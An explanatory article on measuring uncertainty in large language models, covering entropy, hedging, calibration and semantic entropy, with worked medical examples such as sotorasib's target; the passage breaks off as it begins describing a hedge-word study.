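# Statistical and in-dialogue uncertainty in large language models, and why clinical vocabulary strains both

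## What it means for a language model to be uncertain

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions are probabilities, which measure how strongly the model favoured the words in its reply over others. The reply may also express uncertainty in words, such as "perhaps" or "I don't know". Researchers therefore look for uncertainty in both the probabilities and the wording, and hope to use it to decide which answers to trust. This would be very useful in medicine, because a model can state a wrong dose as fluently as a right one, but medical vocabulary makes both kinds of uncertainty harder to measure.

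### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words usually get one token each, and rarer words break into several.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the prediction step with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. In a toy version with four tokens, the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of these powers, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text to get probabilities for the next token.

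Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44 times in a hundred and "that" 8 times. Most chat systems sample, which is why a question asked twice can get two different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. The software divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between them. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95.

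### Entropy

The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For an outcome with probability $p$, the quantity $-\ln p$ is often called surprise. It is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

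Suppose a model gives four candidate tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The most likely token has a surprise of 0.36 and contributes 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.25 to the entropy. Each of the others has a surprise of 2.30 and contributes 0.23, so the entropy is 0.94 nats. It would be 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens, if all four were equally likely, and zero if one token had probability 1.

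Entropy describes the whole distribution, not just the token sampled from it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to distinguish uncertainty, which is a property of the question, from confidence, which is a property of a particular answer. Many papers treat the two as opposites. In the example above, the uncertainty is 0.94 nats whichever token is sampled, but the confidence is 0.7 for the most likely token and 0.1 for any other.

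Entropy also depends on the temperature. For the "So long and thanks for" distribution, it is 1.21 nats at temperature 1, 0.93 at 0.5 and 0.19 at 0.1, although the network's scores are the same in all three cases. An entropy value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature used to compute it.

All this concerns a single position in the text. A reply has many positions, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the entropy over whole answers, or over their meanings, is harder to compute.

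### Two kinds of uncertainty in one medical answer

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the medical question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" as an example. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, the mutant form of the protein KRAS that this cancer drug blocks. A model that is unsure may answer G12C on one run and G12D, a different mutation, on the next.

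If the final letter is its own token and the model gives "C" a probability of 0.55 and "D" 0.45, the entropy at that position is 0.69 nats, almost exactly that of a coin toss. If sampling picks "D", the user reads "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" and can't tell from the sentence that "C" was slightly more likely.

A model might give "C" a probability of 0.97 and "D" 0.03, for an entropy of 0.13 nats, and reply, "Sotorasib probably targets KRAS G12C, but please check with a pharmacist." The wording is cautious even though the model puts nearly all the probability on "C".

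The terms "statistical uncertainty" and "in-dialogue uncertainty" come from *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024). Statistical uncertainty is computed from the output probabilities or from the spread of repeated answers. In-dialogue uncertainty is the uncertainty a reply expresses, through hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" or through "I don't know". A simple way to measure it is to count the hedge words.

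Nothing in how a language model works forces its statistical and in-dialogue uncertainty to agree. A hedge is made of tokens, and the model has learned from its training text when those tokens usually appear. It can assign a probability near 1 to each token of "I don't know", so that the distribution is narrow at every step even though the reply expresses complete ignorance. Polite caution around medicines is common in training text, so "probably" may reflect the topic more than any doubt about the letter C.

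### Hedging, declining, and giving a number

"The model said it wasn't sure" can describe three different behaviours.

One form of uncertainty in dialogue is the unprompted hedge, as when a user asks about sotorasib and the model includes "probably" in its answer. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the study of hedges to the linguist George Lakoff's 1973 work, which challenged the idea that sentences are simply true or false. A hedge lets a speaker commit to a claim less than fully. The degree of commitment depends on context, so "probably" has no fixed numerical value.

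Saying "I don't know" goes further, because the user may get no answer, although the reply can still include one. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, call a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." partial abstention. "The cause of this disease is unknown" sounds similar but is a claim about the state of medicine, which the model could make with full confidence and get right or wrong.

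Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when a user asks how sure it is, such as "85%". The model generates this figure as text, just as it generates the answer. The software doesn't take it from the answer's token probabilities, so a model that writes "85%" may have given its answer a probability of 0.4.

Researchers disagree about whether to ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. Tomani and colleagues prefer not to, because people don't demand percentages in ordinary conversation and because the extra request takes more computation. *I-CALM* (2026) defends asking, on the grounds that a model deciding within its reply whether to answer needs a signal it can put into words, and that scores computed afterwards from token probabilities vary with answer length and the rule for combining them. Both positions seem reasonable for the uses their proponents have in mind. Applying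 a conclusion about one behaviour to another causes trouble, and this is an easy mistake to make because, as *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) observes, evaluations have generally examined hedging, stated confidence and abstention in isolation.

One possible aim for hedging is to track the truth, so that hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose a more modest aim called faithful uncertainty, which requires the wording to match the model's internal state. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. The flat statement about G12D above fails this standard, since a second run would more likely than not have produced G12C. But a model that wrongly answers G12D on every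 run, without a hedge, meets it.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A spread-out distribution can have more than one cause. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" without mentioning an ulcer, kidney disease or a pregnancy, any of which could change the answer. Even a model with perfect knowledge of pharmacology would have to divide its probability among several replies. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The sotorasib question is complete and has one answer, so a model that divides its probability between two letters lacks a fact, and its uncertainty is epistemic.

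Entropy does not reveal which of the two is present, a limitation that *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes for token probabilities in particular. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a laboratory trains two copies of a model and puts a yes-or-no question to both. In one scenario each copy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. In another, one copy gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. The average over the copies is 0.5 in both scenarios, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. A standard formula splits this total:

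$$\text{entropy of the average} = \text{average of the entropies} + \text{disagreement between copies}$$

When both copies of the model assign a probability of 0.5, their average entropy is 0.69 and they do not disagree, so the formula classifies all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. When one copy assigns 1 and the other assigns 0, each has zero entropy and the whole 0.69 comes from their disagreement, so the uncertainty is classified as epistemic. The averaged distribution is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only that distribution cannot tell them apart.

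Even when the copies are available, the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are open to dispute. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, examine almost exactly the case of contradicting copies. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum there if it means disagreement, but close to its minimum if it is measured by how many different models remain compatible with the data, since only two are left. Kirchhof and colleagues also raise a more practical objection to the textbook definition of aleatoric uncertainty as the part that nobody can reduce. The uncertainty in the ibuprofen question is irreducible only for a model that must answer at once; a model that can ask "Do you have a history of stomach ulcers?" can reduce it quite easily. *Mind the Ambiguity* keeps the traditional definition but proposes a system that asks for clarification before it answers, which rather supports the objection.

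For a medical user, the useful way to distinguish kinds of uncertainty is probably by their remedies. If the question leaves out necessary facts, the system should ask for them. It should look the answer up or decline when the model's knowledge is inadequate.

Some medical events involve chance that neither a better question nor a better model removes. *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) mentions the spread of a cancer and the flare-ups of multiple sclerosis. The right reply to a question about such an event is a probability, and a model could give the same correct probability on every run, so its answer would be certain even though the patient's future is not. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model may also have the answer and still produce varied replies, because several phrasings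 are equally good.

A lack of knowledge can also produce no spread at all, and this case matters more for safety. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, changing from run to run. They distinguish these from errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently. If most of the text about sotorasib had said G12D, a model might give "D" a probability of 0.99 and write it without a hedge. Its statistical and in-dialogue uncertainty would both be low.

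### How to judge an uncertainty score

A method that attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer should have two separate properties. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration means that the confidence matches how often the answers are right, so about 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 should be right. Doctors know both ideas from risk prediction. As *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* explains, when a well-calibrated model predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients, 30% of that group go on to have the event.

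Here are ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, in order of confidence.

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score (a lower confidence) than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer at 0.95 has higher confidence than the right ones at 0.94 and 0.92, and the other 22 pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92, which is very good as a ranking.

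The scores are poor as probabilities, since they average 0.93 but only 60% of the answers are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The seven answers above 0.9 have an average confidence of 0.96, and 86% of them are right, a gap of 0.10. The three answers between 0.8 and 0.9 have an average confidence of 0.86, and none is right, a gap of 0.86. The weighted average is 0.33, where zero would be perfect.

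Yona and colleagues describe the opposite case, a method that assigns 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time. The method is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. On the ten answers here, it would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

Some studies report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* cautions that discrimination and calibration both affect this score, so it may be better to evaluate them separately. For the ten answers, the scores in the table have a Brier score of 0.31, while the constant 0.6 has a better one, 0.24, even though it cannot identify any errors.

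For most purposes, the scores in the table are still a better starting point than a constant score, because calibration is easier to repair than ranking. Rescaling a constant score would still give every answer the same score, so it couldn't rank them. Spreading the table's scores over a wider range while keeping their order would bring them closer to the true rates without changing the AUROC. This requires some labelled data, meaning answers that people have already marked right or wrong.

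These properties affect abstention, which means declining to answer, or withholding an answer, because the uncertainty is too high. The model may abstain in its own words, or software around it may compare a score with a threshold and hold the answer back. With a threshold of 0.9, a system would withhold three of the ten answers, all of them wrong, and accuracy on the rest would rise from 60% to 86%. Withholding every answer scored 0.95 or lower would leave four answers, all right, but two right answers would be lost. Unless the scores rank every right answer above every wrong one, any threshold will either let some wrong answers through or withhold some right ones.

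The trade-off also shows why calibration matters. A clinic that treated the scores as accurate probabilities and required at least 80% confidence would release all ten answers, including the four wrong ones. Ranking the answers by score could catch three of these errors, but only if the clinic had learned from past answers where to set the threshold.

A model can have reasons to abstain besides low confidence. Wen and colleagues describe a system that considers whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its reply, and whether the question and reply are acceptable by human values. The system refuses outright if any of these is zero, and answers in full only if all are at their maximum. Under this scheme, the system could be justified in holding back on the ibuprofen question even if the model were completely confident about the pharmacology.

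### What clinical language adds

Clinical language strains these measures in several ways, starting with how words are split into tokens. Most models get their vocabulary from a procedure that begins with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbours in a large body of text, so common words end up whole while rare ones stay in pieces. *Specialised or Generic?* (Warr, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a general-purpose vocabulary cuts "bronchovasculature" into seven parts, b-ron-ch-ov-as-cul-ature. Even the name of a household drug can be split, as in *MedEIR* (2025), where one general tokenizer divides "ibuprofen" into ib-up-ro-fen.

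Medical terms have meaningful parts. *Infusing clinical knowledge into tokenisers for language models* (2024) lists endings such as -itis and -penia, which recur in the names of diseases. The statistical procedure that splits words into tokens has no information about these parts, and *How Important Is Tokenization in French Medical Masked Language Models?* (2024) notes that its splits are often arbitrary. Each token has its own probability distribution, so uncertainty about a single medical term is spread over several tokens.

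Medicine also often has several names for the same condition. "Myocardial infarction", "heart attack" and "MI" all mean the same thing, and a model that puts nearly all its probability on that diagnosis may split it among the three names, which raises the entropy even though the diagnosis is not in doubt. Abbreviations create the reverse problem, because one string can have several meanings. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, so ten answers of "MS" may not all mean the same thing.

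Finally, some pairs of terms are spelled almost alike but have opposite meanings. "Hypoglycaemia" is too little sugar in the blood and "hyperglycaemia" is too much. If a model alternates between the two, a measure that compares answers by their spelling would rate it as fairly consistent, even though the first condition is treated with sugar and the second often with insulin.

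## Semantic entropy: scoring the meaning of a sentence

A model that answers the sotorasib question in a full sentence produces about ten token distributions, and the user wants a single score for all of them. The probability of the sentence is easy to compute, but it depends on the sentence's length and wording as well as on any uncertainty about the drug's target.

### The probability of a whole answer

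Call the question $x$ and the answer $s$, with tokens $s_1$ to $s_N$. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)$$

The network has already computed every factor while generating the answer. Software usually works with the negative log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum and equals the total surprise of the tokens:

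$$-\ln P(s \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)$$

Suppose a model gives every token in its answer a probability of 0.9. A five-token answer then has a probability of 0.59 and a negative log-likelihood of 0.53, while a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.12 and a negative log-likelihood of 2.11. Each token is equally probable in both answers, so a system that withheld improbable answers would mostly withhold long ones.

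The usual correction is length normalisation, which divides the negative log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Both answers then score 0.105. Some researchers report the exponential of this average, which is 1.11 for both answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists this measure under its usual name, perplexity.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that dividing by length amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. This is only sometimes roughly true, and the practice has little theoretical justification. In their experiments, dividing by length had a large effect on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage, where the reference answers vary in length. It had no effect on TriviaQA, a trivia set whose answers are mostly single words or very short phrases.

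Normalisation also averages important tokens with unimportant ones. If a model gives the "C" in "G12C" a probability of 0.55 and every other token 0.99, the normalised score is 0.30 for a two-token answer but 0.07 for a ten-token sentence, although the model is equally unsure of the mutation in both.

### Predictive entropy and the paraphrase problem

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers:

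$$\text{PE}(x) = -\sum_{s} P(s \mid x) \ln P(s \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every answer the model could write. Vocabularies now exceed a hundred thousand tokens (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024, *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*), so there are more than $10^{25}$ possible five-token answers. Software therefore samples a few answers and averages their negative log-likelihoods. This estimate is noisy because an improbable answer has a large negative log-likelihood, so whether the sample includes one can change the average a lot. Aichberger and colleagues tested this on artificial distributions with a 20-token vocabulary and four-token answers, which give 160,000 possible answers, few enough to compute the true entropy. Estimates from small samples varied widely.

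Even an exact entropy could mislead, because it treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. Kuhn and colleagues consider a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with probability 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "Rome" and 0.1 on "London", which gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. If the model instead puts 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "It's Paris" and 0.1 on "London", the entropy is still 0.94, even though 90% of the probability is now on one city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33. Semantic entropy does this addition automatically for sampled answers.

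### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method, and Farquhar and colleagues, an overlapping team, developed it further in their 2024 paper in *Nature*.

The method starts by asking the model the same question several times, usually ten. The temperature has to be high enough for alternatives to appear but low enough for the answers to stay sensible. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. They also generated one answer at 0.1, as the model's best attempt, and used the entropy of the other ten to predict whether it was right.

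The software then identifies which answers mean the same thing. It uses an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second (meaning the second must be true if the first is), contradicts it, or does neither. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other.

Testing entailment in only one direction isn't enough. "Bacterial pneumonia" and "viral pneumonia" both entail "pneumonia", so a one-way test could put all three in the same group, and two conflicting diagnoses would look like agreement.

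The entailment model takes the question as input along with each answer, because a short answer such as "Paris" makes no claim by itself. As an answer to the question about France, it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model with extra training on MNLI, a general-purpose collection of labelled sentence pairs. They checked its judgments against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Both datasets cover everyday subjects, and a model that treats "MI" and "heart attack" as different conditions would count one diagnosis as two. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred to use GPT-3.5, a general chat model, to judge whether one answer entailed the other.

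The software goes through the answers in order, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group when nothing matches. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in its group, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

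Since only the sampled answers are available, Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group totals to add up to 1. They also offer discrete semantic entropy, which ignores the token probabilities and estimates $P(c \mid x)$ as the fraction of sampled answers in the group. This version works on commercial models whose token probabilities aren't disclosed, and in the researchers' tests it did about as well as the full version.

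### A worked example

Here are ten invented answers to "What is the target of Sotorasib?", all worded differently. Six mean KRAS G12C, three mean KRAS G12D, and one names EGFR, a different cancer protein. The fourth column shows the sum of the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group. An answer's length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

| Meaning | Answers | Share by count | Summed probability | Share by probability |
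|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.60 | 5.3 | 0.65 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.29 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The discrete version uses each group's share of the ten answers. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 nats, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. Comparing the answers as strings of characters would have produced ten groups and an entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers.

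The probabilities add up to 8.2, so they have to be rescaled. The shares in the last column give an entropy of 0.81. This is a little lower than the discrete value because the EGFR answer was improbable and now counts for less.

The maximum entropy depends on the number of samples, so raw values from different studies are hard to compare. It is 2.32 bits with five samples, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) notes, and 3.32 bits with ten. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the entropy by its maximum, which puts every score between 0 and 1. The discrete score here becomes 0.39.

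The entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose two of the six G12C answers had said only "KRAS". "KRAS G12C" entails "KRAS" but not the other way round, so the software would put the vaguer answers in a separate group, and the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.28. It is debatable whether the entropy should rise. The vaguer answers are compatible with the others, but someone choosing a treatment needs to know the mutation.

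### The 2024 *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), NQ-Open (real Google queries), SVAMP (school arithmetic problems) and BioASQ (life sciences questions). They took 400 test questions from each and withheld supporting passages, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. Six models answered in single sentences: LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral Instruct. The researchers used GPT-4 to grade the answers as right or wrong against the reference answers.

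Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Naive entropy, which is length-normalised predictive entropy without grouping, scored 0.691. A method called P(True) scored 0.698. It gives the model a list of its own sampled answers, prompts it to judge whether a proposed answer is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence. A classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.687.

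These models are now very old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Still, semantic entropy consistently outperformed naive entropy, scoring between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved as models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues expected it might become more competitive with very capable models.

Earlier experiments by Kuhn and colleagues help explain why the method works. With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, ten answers to a TriviaQA question fell into an average of 1.89 groups when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Simply counting the groups gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, where counting gave 0.66 and semantic entropy gave 0.77.

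One of the biomedical questions in the *Nature* study asked what the protein STARD10 does. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids (fats and related molecules). LLaMA 2 Chat 70B first described it as a negative regulator of the mTOR pathway, which controls cell growth. In further samples, the model said the protein was involved in the cell's internal skeleton, in the recombination of genes when sex cells form, and in lipid metabolism. Each answer is fluent and specific, so a reader who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it. Semantic entropy flags the question because the answers differ in meaning. Naive entropy also flags it, because the wordings differ too.

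In another example, semantic entropy did worse than naive entropy. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the same model sometimes generated "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put the year and the full date in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. The difference is unimportant for most purposes, but the entailment model isn't given the user's reason for needing the date. The "KRAS" answers above raise the same problem, and merging every vague answer with a precise one would be a risky way to solve it.

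### Longer answers

A paragraph contains many claims, so two paragraphs may agree on some and differ on others. Sampling each sentence again doesn't help much. In a biography, one sample might describe the person's family next and another their career, which shows uncertainty about the order of topics rather than the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a language model to split the paragraph into separate claims and to write, for each claim, six questions it could answer. For example, a paragraph about sotorasib might claim that the drug blocks KRAS G12C, and one question could be "Which mutant protein does sotorasib block?" The original model answered each question three times, as briefly as possible. They then computed the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and averaged the result over the six questions.

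They tried this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people, each notable enough for a Wikipedia page but with little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers found 45 of them false. Since GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, they used the discrete version of semantic entropy. It had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

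The procedure takes a lot of computation. At six questions per claim and three answers per question, 150 claims require 2,700 new answers, plus the entailment checks. Farquhar and colleagues identify the question-writing step as the main source of errors, because the questions sometimes miss an obvious part of the claim.

GPT-4 also often declined to answer. Several replies of "unknown" would normally form one group with zero entropy, which the method would treat as certainty about the answer. The researchers therefore added a rule based on the uncertainty expressed in the replies. If more than half of the answers contained "unknown", "unclear", "not available" or "not provided", they set the entropy to its maximum.

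### Errors that don't change

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among answers, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats. If all ten answers say that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, there is one group and the entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that an answer is true.

Their tests marked every wrong answer as wrong whatever its cause, so repeated errors counted against the method. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. That is a fair point about confabulations, but a doctor deciding whether to trust an answer needs to catch errors of every kind, so 0.790 is the relevant figure for that purpose.

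*Evaluating Escalation Signals* suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch some of the repeated errors, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time and still assign its tokens a low probability. But we would also expect low token probabilities and a single meaning when there are many good ways to phrase an answer, and grouping answers by meaning was intended to remove that effect. Neither signal will catch a repeated error if the model also assigns each token a high probability.

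### Cheaper and newer scores

Later work has tried to improve the grouping or to avoid generating so many answers.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, noticed that newer models tend to give longer answers, and that longer answers fall into more groups. When all ten land in separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 nats whether the answers are nearly identical or have nothing in common. Their replacement has no groups and measures the similarity $f$ between every pair of answers $a_i$ and $a_j$:

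$$\text{SNNE}(x) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(\frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

The inner sum is large when an answer has close neighbours, so the score is low when the answers resemble one another. The constant $\tau$ controls how much the closest neighbours dominate the sum. If $f$ equals a suitable constant for two answers in the same group and minus infinity for two answers in different groups, the formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy.

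In medicine, the choice of $f$ would worry me more than the formula itself. For their main results, Nguyen and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" shares three of its four words with "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D", but only two with "It blocks KRAS G12C". ROUGE-L would therefore score the contradiction as more similar than the paraphrase.

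Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, keep the groups but let an answer belong partly to several. They object that strict grouping can depend on the order in which the answers are processed, and that it magnifies the entailment model's mistakes. Their similarity measure combines entailment with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts on related topics close together. Embeddings alone did worse, probably because two answers can share a topic and still contradict each other.

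Aichberger and colleagues return to scoring a single answer, generated by greedy decoding, using its negative log-likelihood without length normalisation. They argue that entropy is only one way to summarise a distribution. Another is the probability that a sampled answer differs from the most likely one, which requires only the probability of the most likely answer. Greedy decoding usually comes close to finding that answer, and dividing by length would spoil the approximation. However, the score ignores paraphrases. In the Paris example, it would use the 0.5 for "Paris" and leave out the 0.4 for "It's Paris".

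*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) estimates uncertainty from only part of an answer. Its score, Logit Magnitude, uses the network's raw scores, before softmax, for the leading candidate tokens. It averages over the positions with the highest values and stops once new tokens no longer change which positions those are. One test used emrQA, a set of questions about electronic medical records.

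The table gives each method's AUROC beside that of semantic entropy in the same test.

| Study | Generated answers | Test | New score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3.1-8B, five question sets including BioASQ | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Li and Du | 10 | Llama-3.1-8B, four question sets including BioASQ | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Aichberger and colleagues | 1 | Six models, three question sets | 0.72 | 0.69 to 0.71, depending on the version |
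| Zhu and colleagues | Part of 1 | Qwen3.5-4B, emrQA | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The gains from better grouping are modest. On BioASQ, Li and Du improved on semantic entropy by 0.007 to 0.035 across four models. In their Llama-3.1-8B test, a much simpler score, the average similarity between answers, came within 0.004 of their method. The number of samples mattered more. With Llama-3.2-1B, their average AUROC rose from 0.73 with three answers to 0.77 with five and 0.81 with ten, and stayed there with fifty.

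The single-answer methods are more interesting, mainly because they generate fewer tokens. On emrQA with Qwen3.5-4B, semantic entropy needed 430 generated tokens per question and Logit Magnitude needed 38. With Gemma4-4B they needed 216 and 18, and Logit Magnitude again scored higher, 0.74 to 0.67. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, semantic entropy had a small lead with the Qwen model. Zhu and colleagues also report that their Logit Magnitude score failed on emrQA with the older Llama 3, which they attribute to poorly calibrated raw scores.

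*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes another way to save computation, the semantic entropy probe. This small predictor estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal state in a single pass, so it avoids sampling, which takes five to ten times as much computation.

Zhu and colleagues also found that Logit Magnitude worked best when it averaged over roughly one to ten tokens on the general question sets, but 20 to 50 on emrQA, the clinical set. They infer that uncertainty in medical answers is spread over more specialised tokens. That is plausible given how medical terms split into tokens, but answer length may explain part of the difference, since the Qwen model's answers averaged 43 tokens on emrQA and fewer than 20 on the other two sets.

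AUROC values from different studies aren't directly comparable, because they depend heavily on how answers are marked. Aichberger and colleagues marked the same short answers in two ways. Their score had an average AUROC of about 0.83 when they judged correctness by word overlap with the reference, and 0.72 when a language model marked the answers. On full sentences, also marked by a language model, its AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.65, and discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC for three of the six models.

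A score can also rank answers well but be very poorly calibrated. In one test of Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 for semantic entropy but an expected calibration error of 0.45. Stated confidence was worse on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.60 and a calibration error of 0.57. On another benchmark, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 and stated confidence 0.47, so neither was much different from guessing.

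## Entropy and hedge words compared on the same answers

Semantic entropy depends little on how cautiously a model phrases its answers. Tomani and colleagues measured entropy and hedge words in replies from the same models. Entropy was better at identifying wrong answers, and hedge words were better at identifying unanswerable questions.

### The design of the study

The measure of in-dialogue uncertainty is the number of hedge words in a reply, counted from a fixed list taken from earlier research on hedging in informal text. If "perhaps" and "maybe" are on the list, "Perhaps it's KRAS G12C, or maybe G12D" scores 2. The count takes almost no computation and doesn't require token probabilities.

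The researchers did not ask the models for a confidence figure, partly because such a request is costly and unnatural. They also wanted to know whether models hedge without prompting, and asking for a percentage could have changed the replies. They warn that methods relying on special prompts or extra training can be sensitive to changes in the type of question.

They tested Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size comes in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge which replies they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more replies like those.

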